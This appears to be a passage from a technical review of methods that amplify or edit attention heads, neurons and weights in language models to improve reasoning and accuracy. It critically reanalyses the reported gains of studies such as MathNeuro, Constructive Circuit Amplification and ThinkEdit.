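On these tasks, changing only the length of activations worked about as well as changing their direction too. That is encouraging for amplification, but α can be negative, so the trained solutions mix amplified, weakened and reversed outputs. Each multiplier is also tied to a fixed token position, so every prompt had to have the same length. A later variant in the same paper computes each multiplier from the activation and can handle prompts of varying length. Both tasks only test which of two given tokens the model prefers, which is much easier to control than the answer to a multi-step problem.

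### Amplifying a "reasoning" module

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, tried amplification on a standard mathematics benchmark. Their method for selecting heads, called SAMD, represents a concept as a vector v and scores each head by how closely its output points in the same direction:

score of head h = average over prompts of cos(a_h, v)

Here a_h is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The highest-scoring heads form a "module", and the intervention, called SAMI, multiplies all their outputs by the same number.

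For reasoning, they computed v from the first 100 test prompts of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and selected the five heads that best matched it. When a concept has a natural opposite, SAMD subtracts the average activation on contrasting prompts. They used no contrasting set for reasoning, so v is the average of the residual stream on mathematics prompts. It contains whatever those prompts have in common, including their format and any direction present in all text.

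The cosine also doesn't measure how much a head contributes. A head whose output has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 adds 0.6 along v, while a head with length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.5 adds only 0.25, yet SAMD ranks the second head higher. Since neither v nor the score depends on the correct answers, a high-scoring head may have no effect on whether the model gets a problem right.

The benchmark has 1,319 test questions, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into answers:

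| Model | Multiplier | Score before | Score after | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 84.61% | 85.44% | 11 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.2 | 54.36% | 56.71% | 31 |

The 1.6% improvement in Su and colleagues' summary is the average of these two gains, in percentage points. The sampling error of a single score is about 13 questions for Llama and 18 for Gemma, so the Llama gain could easily be chance, while the Gemma gain is more promising. A question-by-question comparison could be more decisive, but it requires knowing how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which cannot be worked out from the totals. Su and colleagues chose both multipliers by grid search, and they do not mention in their main text using separate questions for it. If they searched on the test questions, the gains are somewhat too high.

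Scores on other tests changed by similar amounts. On MBPP+, a test of short programming tasks, the Llama model lost 1.8 points, more than it had gained in mathematics, and the Gemma model gained 1.0. Scores on common-sense questions and a second programming test all changed by less than one point.

The same method had much larger effects when the goal was to remove something. In Gemma-2-2B, Su and colleagues found five heads associated with French and multiplied their outputs by −1. The share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Amplifying concept heads was less useful. With the outputs of the "San Francisco" heads multiplied by 10,000, the model was asked for five Californian cities and listed Los Angeles, then San Francisco four times. At that strength, the amplified heads make up nearly all of the residual stream after normalisation, leaving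 later layers little information about the question.

### Selective Neuron Amplification

Akhtar applied the procedure to neurons, with a much larger grid of settings. Akhtar first ran GPT-2 on examples of a task, such as sums, and on neutral descriptive sentences, and computed each neuron's average activation on each set. Akhtar then took the neurons whose average activation increased most on the task and multiplied their outputs, usually by between 1.5 and 3. Varying the layer, the number of neurons and the multiplier gave 24,192 configurations over 12 tasks, which included arithmetic, poetry, coding and logic.

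This selection rule finds neurons that are active on a task, whether or not they help with it. A neuron that responds to digits will rank highly on sums even if it makes the wrong digit more likely. Dai and colleagues had already found in BERT that doubling the outputs of neurons chosen only for high activity slightly lowered the probability of the correct word.

The outcome on these tasks was the probability of the correct token, and the reported gain is relative:

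relative gain = (new probability − old probability) / old probability

On this measure, a rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.026 counts as a gain of 30%, although the model will almost certainly give the same wrong answer as before. The largest possible gain is 4,900% from a starting probability of 0.02, but 100% from 0.5. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, the average gain on arithmetic was 178.98%, from starting probabilities between 0.0002 and 0.0032. Even from 0.0032, a gain of that size leads to a probability below 0.01.

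### Does low confidence predict a benefit?

The claim that a low starting probability predicts a larger gain rests on a rank correlation of −0.762 across the 12 tasks. The ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the gains instead of their order, was not significant. Akhtar also states that baseline capability explains roughly 58% of the variance in outcomes. This figure is the square of 0.762, so it appears to describe the order of the tasks and not the size of the gains.

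A negative rank correlation is weak evidence here, because measuring relative gains produces one by itself. If amplification raised the correct token's logit by the same amount in every task, the tasks with the lowest starting probabilities would show the largest relative gains, and the rank correlation would be exactly −1, which is stronger than the one in the study.

The arithmetic of probabilities only partly explains the smaller gains on the more confident tasks. With a uniform push of 0.25, the gain would fall only from 28% at a starting probability of 0.01 to 25% at 0.10. Akhtar saw a much steeper fall, from an average of 27.85% below 0.07 to rarely more than 7% above 0.10. The circuits may have been saturated, or the tasks may differ in kind, since arithmetic had baselines near zero while coding and logic were in the confident group. No task started between 0.07 and 0.10, so that range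 is untested. A better experiment would compare easy and hard sums within one task and measure the change in the correct token's logit.

A second test does measure accuracy. Akhtar asked GPT-2 Medium whether film reviews from a dataset called SST-2 were positive or negative, and grouped 200 reviews by how far apart the model's two probabilities were:

confidence = |P(positive) − P(negative)| / (P(positive) + P(negative))

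Akhtar first selected neurons by comparing each kind of review with neutral text, but this failed because 53% of the selected neurons were the same for positive and negative reviews. Comparing positive reviews directly with negative ones gave ten neurons for each, with no overlap. Of the five layers searched, only layer 21 consistently improved the least certain group. The following counts come from the paper's percentages.

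| Confidence | Reviews | Correct before | Correct after, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 66 | 23 (34.8%) | 62 (93.9%) |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 89 | 67 (75.3%) | not reported |
| Above 0.60 | 45 | 38 (84.4%) | 38 (84.4%) |
| All | 200 | 128 (64.0%) | not reported |

The average gain in the least certain group was 57.3 points, while the most certain group didn't change under any of 60 configurations. Akhtar takes this as confirmation that confident circuits are saturated. A simpler explanation is that the reviews were grouped by their distance from the decision boundary. At a confidence of 0.30, the two labels' logits differ by 0.62, and at 0.60 they differ by 1.39. Any push of between 0.62 and 1.39 towards "positive" would therefore flip every "negative" answer in the least certain group and none in the most certain group, even if the push had nothing to do with sentiment. The results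 fit this explanation, with no effect at low multipliers and then a steep rise, although the rise required multipliers of around 12.

The gain in the least certain group is also suspiciously large. The model began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably had a bias towards one label, and correcting a bias is easier than improving the model's ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A push towards one label could produce 62 correct answers out of 66 if nearly all of these reviews had that label, or if the push separated positive and negative reviews almost perfectly. If the experiment amplified the "positive" neurons on positive reviews and the "negative" neurons on negative ones, it used the correct labels, which a user of the method would not have.

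Whether the intervention helped overall depends on the middle group, whose results are not reported. This group contains 89 of the 200 reviews. The model already classified most of them correctly, and an intervention strong enough to flip every answer in the least certain group would begin to flip these answers too. Overall accuracy would rise from 64% to 83.5% if the middle group's results stayed the same, but losing 39 correct answers there would erase the gain. The model's confidence is a reasonable guide to which answers will change, but it does not predict whether they will change for the better.

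### One multiplier per head or one per dimension

A head's output is a vector, so a researcher can multiply the whole vector by one number or multiply each dimension by a separate number. Separate numbers can change the output's direction as well as its length. *GAIN* (2026), a method for adapting models to new domains, uses a separate trainable multiplier for each number that enters the attention output matrix. The multipliers start at 1. GPT-2 Large has 46,080 of them, compared with 720 if each head had only one.

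Obidov and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between using one multiplier per head and one per dimension, although they targeted refusal of harmful requests rather than accuracy. They trained both forms on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts in each of five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models refused 96.6% of harmful prompts with one multiplier per head and 96.2% with one per dimension. They still answered 97.7% of ordinary requests with one multiplier per head, compared with 95.9% with one per dimension, and the per-head form did better on this measure in all five models. The extra freedom of per-dimension multipliers made the side effects worse without improving refusal, but the comparison used only 30 training prompts, and more data might change the result.

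Whether the multiplier could vary with the input mattered far more. Instead of a fixed number, Obidov and colleagues compute each multiplier from the head's query vector q, which the head also uses to determine where it attends:

multiplier = exp(λ × f(w · q / √d + b))

Here d is the length of q, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and λ limits the strength of the scaling. Each head has its own trained w and b. The exponential keeps the multiplier positive, so a head's output can grow or shrink but cannot reverse direction. The unchanged models refused 71.2% of the harmful prompts on average. Fixed multipliers raised this to 82.9%, and multipliers that depend on the input raised it to 96.6%. This fits the earlier observation that the same head can help on one question and hurt on the next, since a fixed multiplier has to strengthen the head in both cases.

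They also varied how many heads received a multiplier. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts refused across the five models.

| Heads scaled | With 30 training prompts | With 120 training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

Scaling 20–30% of heads gave the best results, and scaling up to 50% did nearly as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20% is about 205 heads, far more than the five in SAMI's reasoning module. These figures suggest that a search limited to a handful of heads may stop too early. They do not show that it is wise to amplify 205 heads at once, because some of the multipliers weaken heads. When Obidov and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, 74% of the selected heads were the same from one run to the next, compared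 with 20% expected by chance. This selection is more stable than many of the head labels from Causal Head Gating.

Choosing the heads and the multipliers together also helped. With multipliers that depend on the input, choosing the heads first and training the multipliers afterwards gave 92.7%, compared with 96.6% when both were chosen together. With fixed multipliers, the difference was about two points.

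### Running layers twice

A coarser way to strengthen part of a model is to run a block of layers twice. If a layer normally turns the residual stream x into x + u(x), running it twice gives:

x + u(x) + u(x + u(x))

A multiplier of 2 would give x + 2u(x). Repeating the layer gives the same result if the layer's contribution doesn't change the second time, but normally it does, because the second pass takes the output of the first as its input. Repeating a layer is therefore more like adding a step of computation than amplifying an existing one. It also increases the running time, by about 15% for the small models in the main study.

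*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) chooses which blocks to repeat from simple statistics, mainly the point early in the model where successive layers start to change the residual stream by similar amounts. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating the block this method selected raised the score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, the best result of 12 blocks. The paper does not say how many questions the test had, but the reported scores are all multiples of one seventeenth. If there were 17 questions, the gain is seven more correct answers. The paper also presents a drop to 94.1% in another model as evidence that the block must be in exactly the right place, but with 17 questions that drop is a single answer.

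A larger test, with 250 questions, gave a different picture:

| Model | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Mistral gained the most on the short test and lost the most on the long one. Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps small models and harms larger ones. But the sampling error of one of these scores is about eight questions for a model near 50%, and only TinyLlama's gain is well above that. The scoring also accepts any response that contains the expected answer, so a model can raise its score by giving wordier responses. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well above the two larger models in its family, which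 suggests that the wording of answers influenced the scores.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images contain a language model with ordinary attention heads, and two studies rescaled the outputs of these heads. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter models LLaVA and InstructBLIP and 12,647 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They called heads "positive" if replacing them most reduced the probability of correct answers, and "negative" if replacing them most increased the probability of the right answer on questions the model had got wrong.

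They then rescaled the outputs of the top ten positive and top ten negative heads. They multiplied each positive head's output by 1 + s and each negative head's by 1 − s, where s runs from 0 for the weakest head in the group to 1 for the strongest. This doubles the output of the strongest positive head, removes that of the strongest negative head, and leaves the weakest head in each group unchanged.

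| Intervention | LLaVA accuracy | InstructBLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72% | 87.04% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.57% | 87.29% |
| Remove ten negative heads | 88.51% | 90.85% |
| Rescale both kinds | 89.48% | 91.65% |

Removing the negative heads, without amplifying any others, already gave about four-fifths of the gain. Amplifying the positive heads seems to have added at most about one point. Even this is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues did not test amplification alone, and partly weakening the negative heads may work better than removing them. They also selected and tested the heads on the same questions. Selecting them on a random fifth of the questions gave almost the same accuracy on the full set, so the overlap probably explains only a small part of the gain. The same multipliers also raised LLaVA's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points on POPE, a separate test of whether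 models report objects that are not in the image.

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, only amplified heads. They selected heads by where they attend, without measuring any effect on the answer. Heads in early layers that give at least 22% of their attention to the image count as perception heads and receive a multiplier of 1.16. Heads from the third layer onwards that give the image at most 1% of their attention count as reasoning heads and receive a multiplier of 1.30. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, by an average of 4.2 points.

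This is the strongest result for amplification on its own among the studies of heads and neurons here. However, Lu and colleagues tried more than 150 combinations of layer boundaries and chose the final one from the Ocean-R1 model's results on the evaluation benchmarks, rather than on separate validation data. Ocean-R1 then gained 5.4 points on average, while the other two models gained 4.8 and 2.2. The tuning may have inflated the 5.4-point gain, but it is a less likely explanation for the 4.8-point gain.

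Their tests of each group alone also show why a sweep should include combinations. On a set of visual mathematics problems, one model gained 0.4 points when they amplified only its perception heads and lost 3.9 points when they amplified only its reasoning heads. It gained 5.6 points when they amplified both groups.

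## Writing the amplification into the weights

A hook has to run every time the model does. Once a researcher has settled on a multiplier g, they can remove the hook and change the stored weights instead. Each attention head writes to the residual stream through its own block of the output matrix, so multiplying that block by g has exactly the same effect as multiplying the head's output by g. In GPT-2 Medium, the block has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers. To amplify a neuron, the researcher multiplies its vector of output weights by g. In many newer models, several heads share one set of value vectors. To amplify a single head in these models, the researcher must apply the multiplier to the output matrix, because scaling the shared values would amplify the whole group.

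A permanent change makes sense when other people will run the model. The edited model runs in standard software at its original speed, and anyone can train it further. Editing weights also allows changes that multiplying a component's output cannot make, such as scaling a few of the weights inside a neuron or retraining a head.

An edit to the weights applies to every token of every request. It can't stop once the model has read the prompt, and it can't adjust the multiplier to the input, as Obidov and colleagues did to get their best results. Rounding also makes the edit hard to reverse, so it is wise to keep a copy of the original weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Multiplying a weight by 1.01 therefore moves it by one to three steps, and the actual increase ranges from about 0.7% to 1.3%. In a model compressed to 4 bits per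 weight, rounding mostly removes a 1% increase.

### MathNeuro

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, amplified individual weights instead of whole heads or neurons. Their method, MathNeuro, needs only forward passes. It scores the weight W_ij, which connects input j to unit i, as follows:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of the activations that reach the weight, which is the square root of the sum of their squares over all tokens. A weight of 0.02 that receives activations with a norm of 50 scores 1.0, twice as much as a weight of 0.5 that receives activations with a norm of 1. The procedure then has five steps:

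1. Add up each weight's scores over 500 mathematics samples from the training questions of GSM8K or MATH, a harder set of competition problems.
2. Do the same for 500 samples from RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
3. In each layer, list the K% of weights with the highest scores for mathematics and the K% with the highest scores for the other text.
4. Keep the weights that are on the first list but not on the second.
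5. Multiply them all by the same number.

With K set to 15, step 4 left 1.5% to 1.8% of Llama-3.2-1B's weights. Most of the high-scoring weights were therefore common to both kinds of text, which is why Christ and colleagues added the subtraction.

Like Akhtar's rule for choosing neurons, the score doesn't show whether a weight pushes towards right or wrong answers. Step 4 also compares lists rather than scores, so a weight just above the cut-off for mathematics and just below it for reading counts as specific to mathematics even if its two scores are nearly equal.

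The best multipliers were close to 1. Christ and colleagues ruled out values above 1.1 in early trials, then searched between 1.01 and 1.1. On GSM8K, 1.1 worked best or tied for best in the four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and 1.01 worked best in Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, the best values were between 1.01 and 1.05. Su and colleagues used larger multipliers, 1.2 and 1.4, on five heads. One likely reason is that MathNeuro scales weights throughout the attention and feed-forward layers, so a signal can pass through scaled weights many times.

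Relative to their starting values, scores rose by 4–17% on GSM8K and by 5–35% on MATH. The absolute gains on GSM8K were 3 to 6 percentage points. Every model was tested on the same 200 questions, so this amounts to 6 to 12 more correct answers, while the sampling error of a single score near 50% is about seven answers. The reported scores are for the best of eight values of K, from 0.01% to 15%, apparently chosen by its score on those 200 questions. If each value of K changed 20 answers independently and at random, the best of the eight would still gain about six correct answers on average.

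Averaging does little to help here. Christ and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random draws of the samples used for scoring, but with 100 or more samples, the weights selected from two draws overlapped by roughly 95%. The five repetitions therefore tested nearly the same edit on the same questions.

The experiments included the right control, scaling the same number of randomly chosen weights. Random scaling improved GSM8K scores in only some models, whereas MathNeuro improved them in all five. Scaling the top weights without the subtraction in step 4 either lowered scores or raised them slightly. These results suggest that the selection has some value, though a 3-point gain supports this only if it exceeds the gain from random scaling. RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed under any method, including random scaling, so their stability shows that the edit was small but is not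 evidence that it targeted the right weights.

Removal tests give much stronger evidence that these weights matter for mathematics. Setting them to zero wiped out GSM8K performance, while RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as they did after removing random weights. As with heads and neurons, though, showing that a weight is necessary doesn't show that it is too small.

### A repeat of MathNeuro in four languages

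*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GSM8K questions in English, French, German and Hindi. It includes the result for every proportion of weights, so readers can see what is left out when only the best one is reported. Llama-3.2-1B with a multiplier of 1.1 has 20 settings per language, because each of ten proportions was tested with both RACE and MMLU as the other text. The table converts the reported relative changes into questions out of 200.

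| Language | Correct before | Worst setting | Best setting | Average of 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68 | 0.0 | +6.6 | +2.7 |
| French | 37 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +2.2 |
| German | 47 | −2.6 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Hindi | 29 | −3.4 | +1.4 | −0.8 |

The best English setting gives a relative gain of 9.7%, in the middle of the range that Christ and colleagues reported. The average setting gives 4%, or fewer than three questions. One English setting scaled at most one weight in a million and still gained 2.4 questions, which is hard to attribute to better mathematical ability. But no English or French setting lowered the score. All the settings share the same 200 questions, so the 20 results aren't independent, but a small real benefit in those two languages is plausible.

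For the larger models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, Shomali and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.01, and the English scores changed by between −1.4% and +2.4%. They suggest that 1.01 was too small and that models which already do well have less to gain. They read the answers that scaling had corrected and found that the reasoning was mostly the same as before, but the model no longer made an arithmetic slip.

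Removing weights showed that strict scoring can exaggerate an improvement. Setting about 16,000 of the selected weights in Qwen3-4B to zero raised the English score considerably, though it was expected to lower it. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the expected format. A looser rule, which looks for any suitable number, showed only a marginal gain. The edited model had mostly become better at copying the format of the worked examples in its prompt. Before the edit, the strict rule gave 73.5% and the looser rule 81.5%, a gap of 16 questions, which is larger than any English gain from scaling the weights.

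### Constructive Circuit Amplification

MathNeuro examines only what is active during mathematics, while Constructive Circuit Amplification, published in December 2025, starts from the places where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Prakash and colleagues applied it to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of 100 question templates taken from GSM8K, each with 50 versions that use different names and numbers.

**Paired solutions.** The model first solves each question with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. It then samples less probable tokens until it gets a wrong solution if the first was right, or a right one if the first was wrong. Some questions never yield both a right and a wrong solution and are excluded.

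The next task is to find the **pivotal token**, where the two solutions first differ in a way that affects the answer. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gets a problem about 67 fourth graders, 38 of whom are girls. Its right and wrong solutions first differ in whether a comma or a full stop follows "girls". That difference is irrelevant, because the model still reaches the right answer if it continues from the full stop.

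The better method goes through the wrong solution one token at a time. After each token, the model completes the solution greedily, and a program checks the final answer. In the example, after working out that there are 29 boys, the model still finishes correctly from "6 girls were absent, but" and finishes incorrectly once the next word is "no", so "no" is the pivotal token. The training example consists of the text up to "but", the desired next token "the" and the undesired token "no". When greedy decoding gives the wrong solution, the method searches the right one for the first token that makes the final answer correct. Finding a pivotal token in position 40 takes about 40 completions, so this step can use a lot of compute.

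**The mask.** A learned mask then selects the components that favour the desired token. Each component has a number m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes:

new output = m × 2 × output + (1 − m) × output = (1 + m) × output

This is ordinary amplification with g = 1 + m, so a component with m = 1 has its output doubled. Training minimises:

−(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ × Σ m

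The first part rewards a larger logit margin, and the second keeps the set small. The mask covers neurons and the queries, keys and values of attention heads, so it can sharpen a head's attention pattern as well as amplify its output.

The final step discards the multipliers and trains the selected components by gradient descent for 50 steps over the whole set of examples, using the same logit margin but without the penalty. Prakash and colleagues tested the model at intervals on 400 validation questions, kept the best version and ran it on 2,000 test questions.

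Despite the method's name, this last step need not amplify anything. A multiplier changes all of a head's output weights in the same proportion. Gradient descent can change each of the 917,504 value weights of a head in Gemma-2-9B separately, and can turn the head's output in a new direction or make it smaller. It would be easy to check which of these happened. If W is a weight matrix before training and W′ the same matrix afterwards, the multiplier that best describes the change is:

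g = (sum of W′ × W over all entries) / (sum of W × W over all entries)

Training amplified the component if W′ is close to g × W with g above 1, and changed it in some other way if a large difference remains. Prakash and colleagues do not report this comparison, and their results table has no row for a model whose selected components were only doubled. Their scores are therefore evidence about training selected components, but do not show how much amplification alone would improve accuracy.

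### What the mask added

The main results compare training only the components in the mask with training all components on the same examples. They also include LoRA, a standard lightweight fine-tuning method that freezes the model and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. "First difference" means the examples used the first token where the two solutions differ, and "pivotal token" means they used the token found by the step-by-step search.

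| Model | Unchanged | First difference, mask | First difference, no mask | Pivotal token, mask | Pivotal token, no mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 44.0 | 50.2 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

The gains on this test are real, but the mask did not produce them. The 7.4-point gain in Gemma-2-9B is 148 more correct answers, and the results with and without the mask are averages over three training runs. With pivotal tokens, the mask changed the four models' scores by +0.6, −0.7, +0.2 and −1.2 points, while scores varied by 0.5 to 1.5 points between runs. With the first difference, the mask lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 6.2 points and had little effect on the other models.

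Finding the right token mattered much more than finding the right components. Switching from the first difference to the pivotal token raised every score, by 1.8 to 8.5 points with the mask and by 2.2 to 3.0 points without it. A practitioner with limited time would do better to spend it on the training examples than on finding components.

The mask's small percentage also understates how many attention heads it selects. Prakash and colleagues state in their abstract that the method changes as little as 1.59% of components, but that is the largest mask in their results. The smallest is 0.13%, and the mask for Gemma-2-9B with pivotal tokens is 0.17%. Neurons outnumber heads by several hundred to one, so a mask can cover a tiny share of all components and still include a large share of the heads. Gemma-2-9B has 672 query heads, 16 in each of its 42 layers, and the mask selected 337 of them on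 average, along with 194 of the 336 key heads and 135 of the 336 value heads. The query, key and value matrices of these heads hold about 610 million weights, between 6% and 7% of the model. The mask also selected an average of 649 neurons, with a standard deviation of 449 across runs. In Gemma-2-2B, it selected 180 of the 208 query heads.

Even a truly tiny update doesn't show that an ability is located in a few places. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that training 16 numbers raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 76.0% to 80.9% on GSM8K and from 55.0% to 64.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A few trained numbers can change weight matrices in many places, so their count measures how much training had to specify, not how many components it changed.

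A mask might also protect abilities that the training did not target. Prakash and colleagues tested this on two groups of MMLU subjects, on factual questions from TriviaQA, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, with the first two methods using pivotal tokens.

| Model | Training | MMLU humanities | MMLU science and maths | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
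|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mask | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No mask | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mask | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No mask | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Mask | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | No mask | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
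| OLMo-2-13B | LoRA | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mask | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | No mask | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | LoRA | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

None of the three methods did much damage. Averaged over all models and tests, scores rose by 0.2 points with the mask, 0.3 without it and 0.2 with LoRA. The strongest evidence for the mask comes from training on first differences, which lowered Gemma-2-9B's TriviaQA score by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it. This was one of sixteen such comparisons, and the benefit did not recur with pivotal tokens.

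LoRA scored highest in two of the four models but not in the other two. The comparison was unequal because LoRA learned from ordinary training questions and the other methods from pairs of tokens. Prakash and colleagues kept the data separate because they regard the pairs as part of their method and too few for LoRA. LoRA was also very sensitive to its learning rate, scoring 79.3%, 85.0% and 66.8% on Gemma-2-9B at three neighbouring values, so a finer search might change the result.

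A more serious limit is that the training and test questions come from the same 100 templates. Each template supplied 26 questions for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing, so a test question can be a training question with different names and numbers. Prakash and colleagues trained each model only on the templates where it scored below 80%, which left 26 for Gemma-2-9B. If its accuracy on the other 74 stayed the same, its gain of 148 correct answers amounts to a rise of 28 percentage points on those 26 templates. That rise could come from better reasoning or from learning how to solve 26 particular problems. Accuracy on the MMLU science group, which includes several mathematics subjects, rose by no more than 0.8 points in any model.

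### Training random heads, and making circuits smaller

A comparison with unmasked training changes both how many components are trained and which ones, so it can't separate the two effects. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) kept the number of heads fixed. They identified the circuit of about 63 heads, out of 512, that Llama-3.2-1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian. They then trained only those heads and the normalisation weights on 25 to 100 examples in a related language such as Javanese, and compared this with training the same number of random heads from outside the circuit.

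Training the circuit heads raised accuracy in the new languages from 49.8% to 54.4%, and training the random heads raised it to 53.6%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, both reached 58.7%. Training heads that had worked against the correct label in Indonesian gave a slightly better result, 59.7%. The circuit was still clearly the right one by the usual test, since removing it from the larger model cut accuracy in Indonesian by 54% of its original value, while removing random heads cut it by 4%. Training the heads that a model depends on for a task was therefore no better than training heads it hardly uses.

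Training circuit heads preserved other abilities better than training random heads in the smaller model, but not in the larger one. In the smaller model, accuracy on a topic task was 69.3% after training circuit heads and 64.3% after training random ones. In the larger model, it was 68.5% and 70.3%. Both methods preserved far more than training the whole model, which left topic accuracy at 12.2% in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one. Preserving other abilities seems to depend more on training only a few heads than on which heads are trained.

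Training can also change the circuit itself. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a model so that a behaviour fits into fewer connections between components. Each round removes the connections with the least estimated effect, then trains a LoRA correction so that the remaining ones reproduce the original model's output. The method keeps a cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 points and the model predicts other text nearly as well as before. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those the best search found in an unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

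This training does not raise accuracy. Its target is the original model's output, errors included, and the median difference in accuracy from the original model was 0.000. A smaller circuit might be easier to amplify afterwards, but Senthil Kumar did not test this.

### Edits that remove or reverse a direction

Several successful weight edits weaken something instead of strengthening it. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, noticed that models trained to reason step by step sometimes stop thinking too early and then answer wrongly. They collected answers to GSM8K training problems and averaged the residual stream over long chains of thought, with more than 1,000 tokens, and over short ones, with fewer than 100. The difference between the averages gives a direction v for each layer, scaled to length 1. They then picked the 2% of heads whose average output pointed most strongly towards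 short reasoning and changed their output matrices so that each head's output h becomes:

h − (h · v) × v

The edit splits each head's output into a part along v and a remainder, then multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1. The amount removed depends on the head's original output on that input, whereas adding a fixed vector shifts the output equally on every input. The edit also removes any push towards longer reasoning that the same heads provide on other questions. It changes 0.1% of the model's weights.

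The next table shows the accuracy of three models before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Test | 14B | 8B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 → 93.5 | 82.3 → 89.0 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 95.1 → 96.5 | 96.0 → 96.1 | 68.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH, easiest level | 96.3 → 96.5 | 93.5 → 94.1 | 93.0 → 93.9 |
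| MATH, hardest level | 90.3 → 91.2 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 75.5 → 74.9 |
| MATH-500 | 91.5 → 91.8 | 87.3 → 87.6 | 82.2 → 82.7 |

The average gain over the 15 results is 2.43 points. Almost half of it comes from the smallest model's 17.7-point rise on elementary mathematics, and without that result the average is 1.3. Sun and colleagues found that the original model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format on those questions, and that the edited model followed it more reliably. The GSM8K gains of 2.7 to 6.7 points are well above the variation between runs and are the best evidence for the edit, though v was computed from the same kind of question. Scores on the harder MATH questions changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 points.

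*Steer2Edit* (2026) generalises this kind of edit. It adds a term λ × u × kᵀ to each component's weight matrix, which makes the component write an extra amount of the direction u whenever its input resembles k. λ sets the strength for each component, and a formula gives λ, u and k without training. ThinkEdit's change has the same form, with u equal to v and λ set to cancel exactly what the head was writing in that direction.

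The weight edit with the largest gain so far also reversed a direction. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues let an AI agent read and rewrite the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B without gradient-based training, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The agent changed the outputs of 64 neurons in each of two layers, or 0.016% of the weights. According to *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026), the edit subtracts 6 × (u · w) × u from each neuron's output vector w, where u is a unit vector that the agent computed from repetitive and normal text. The part of w along u is therefore multiplied by 1 − 6 = −5.

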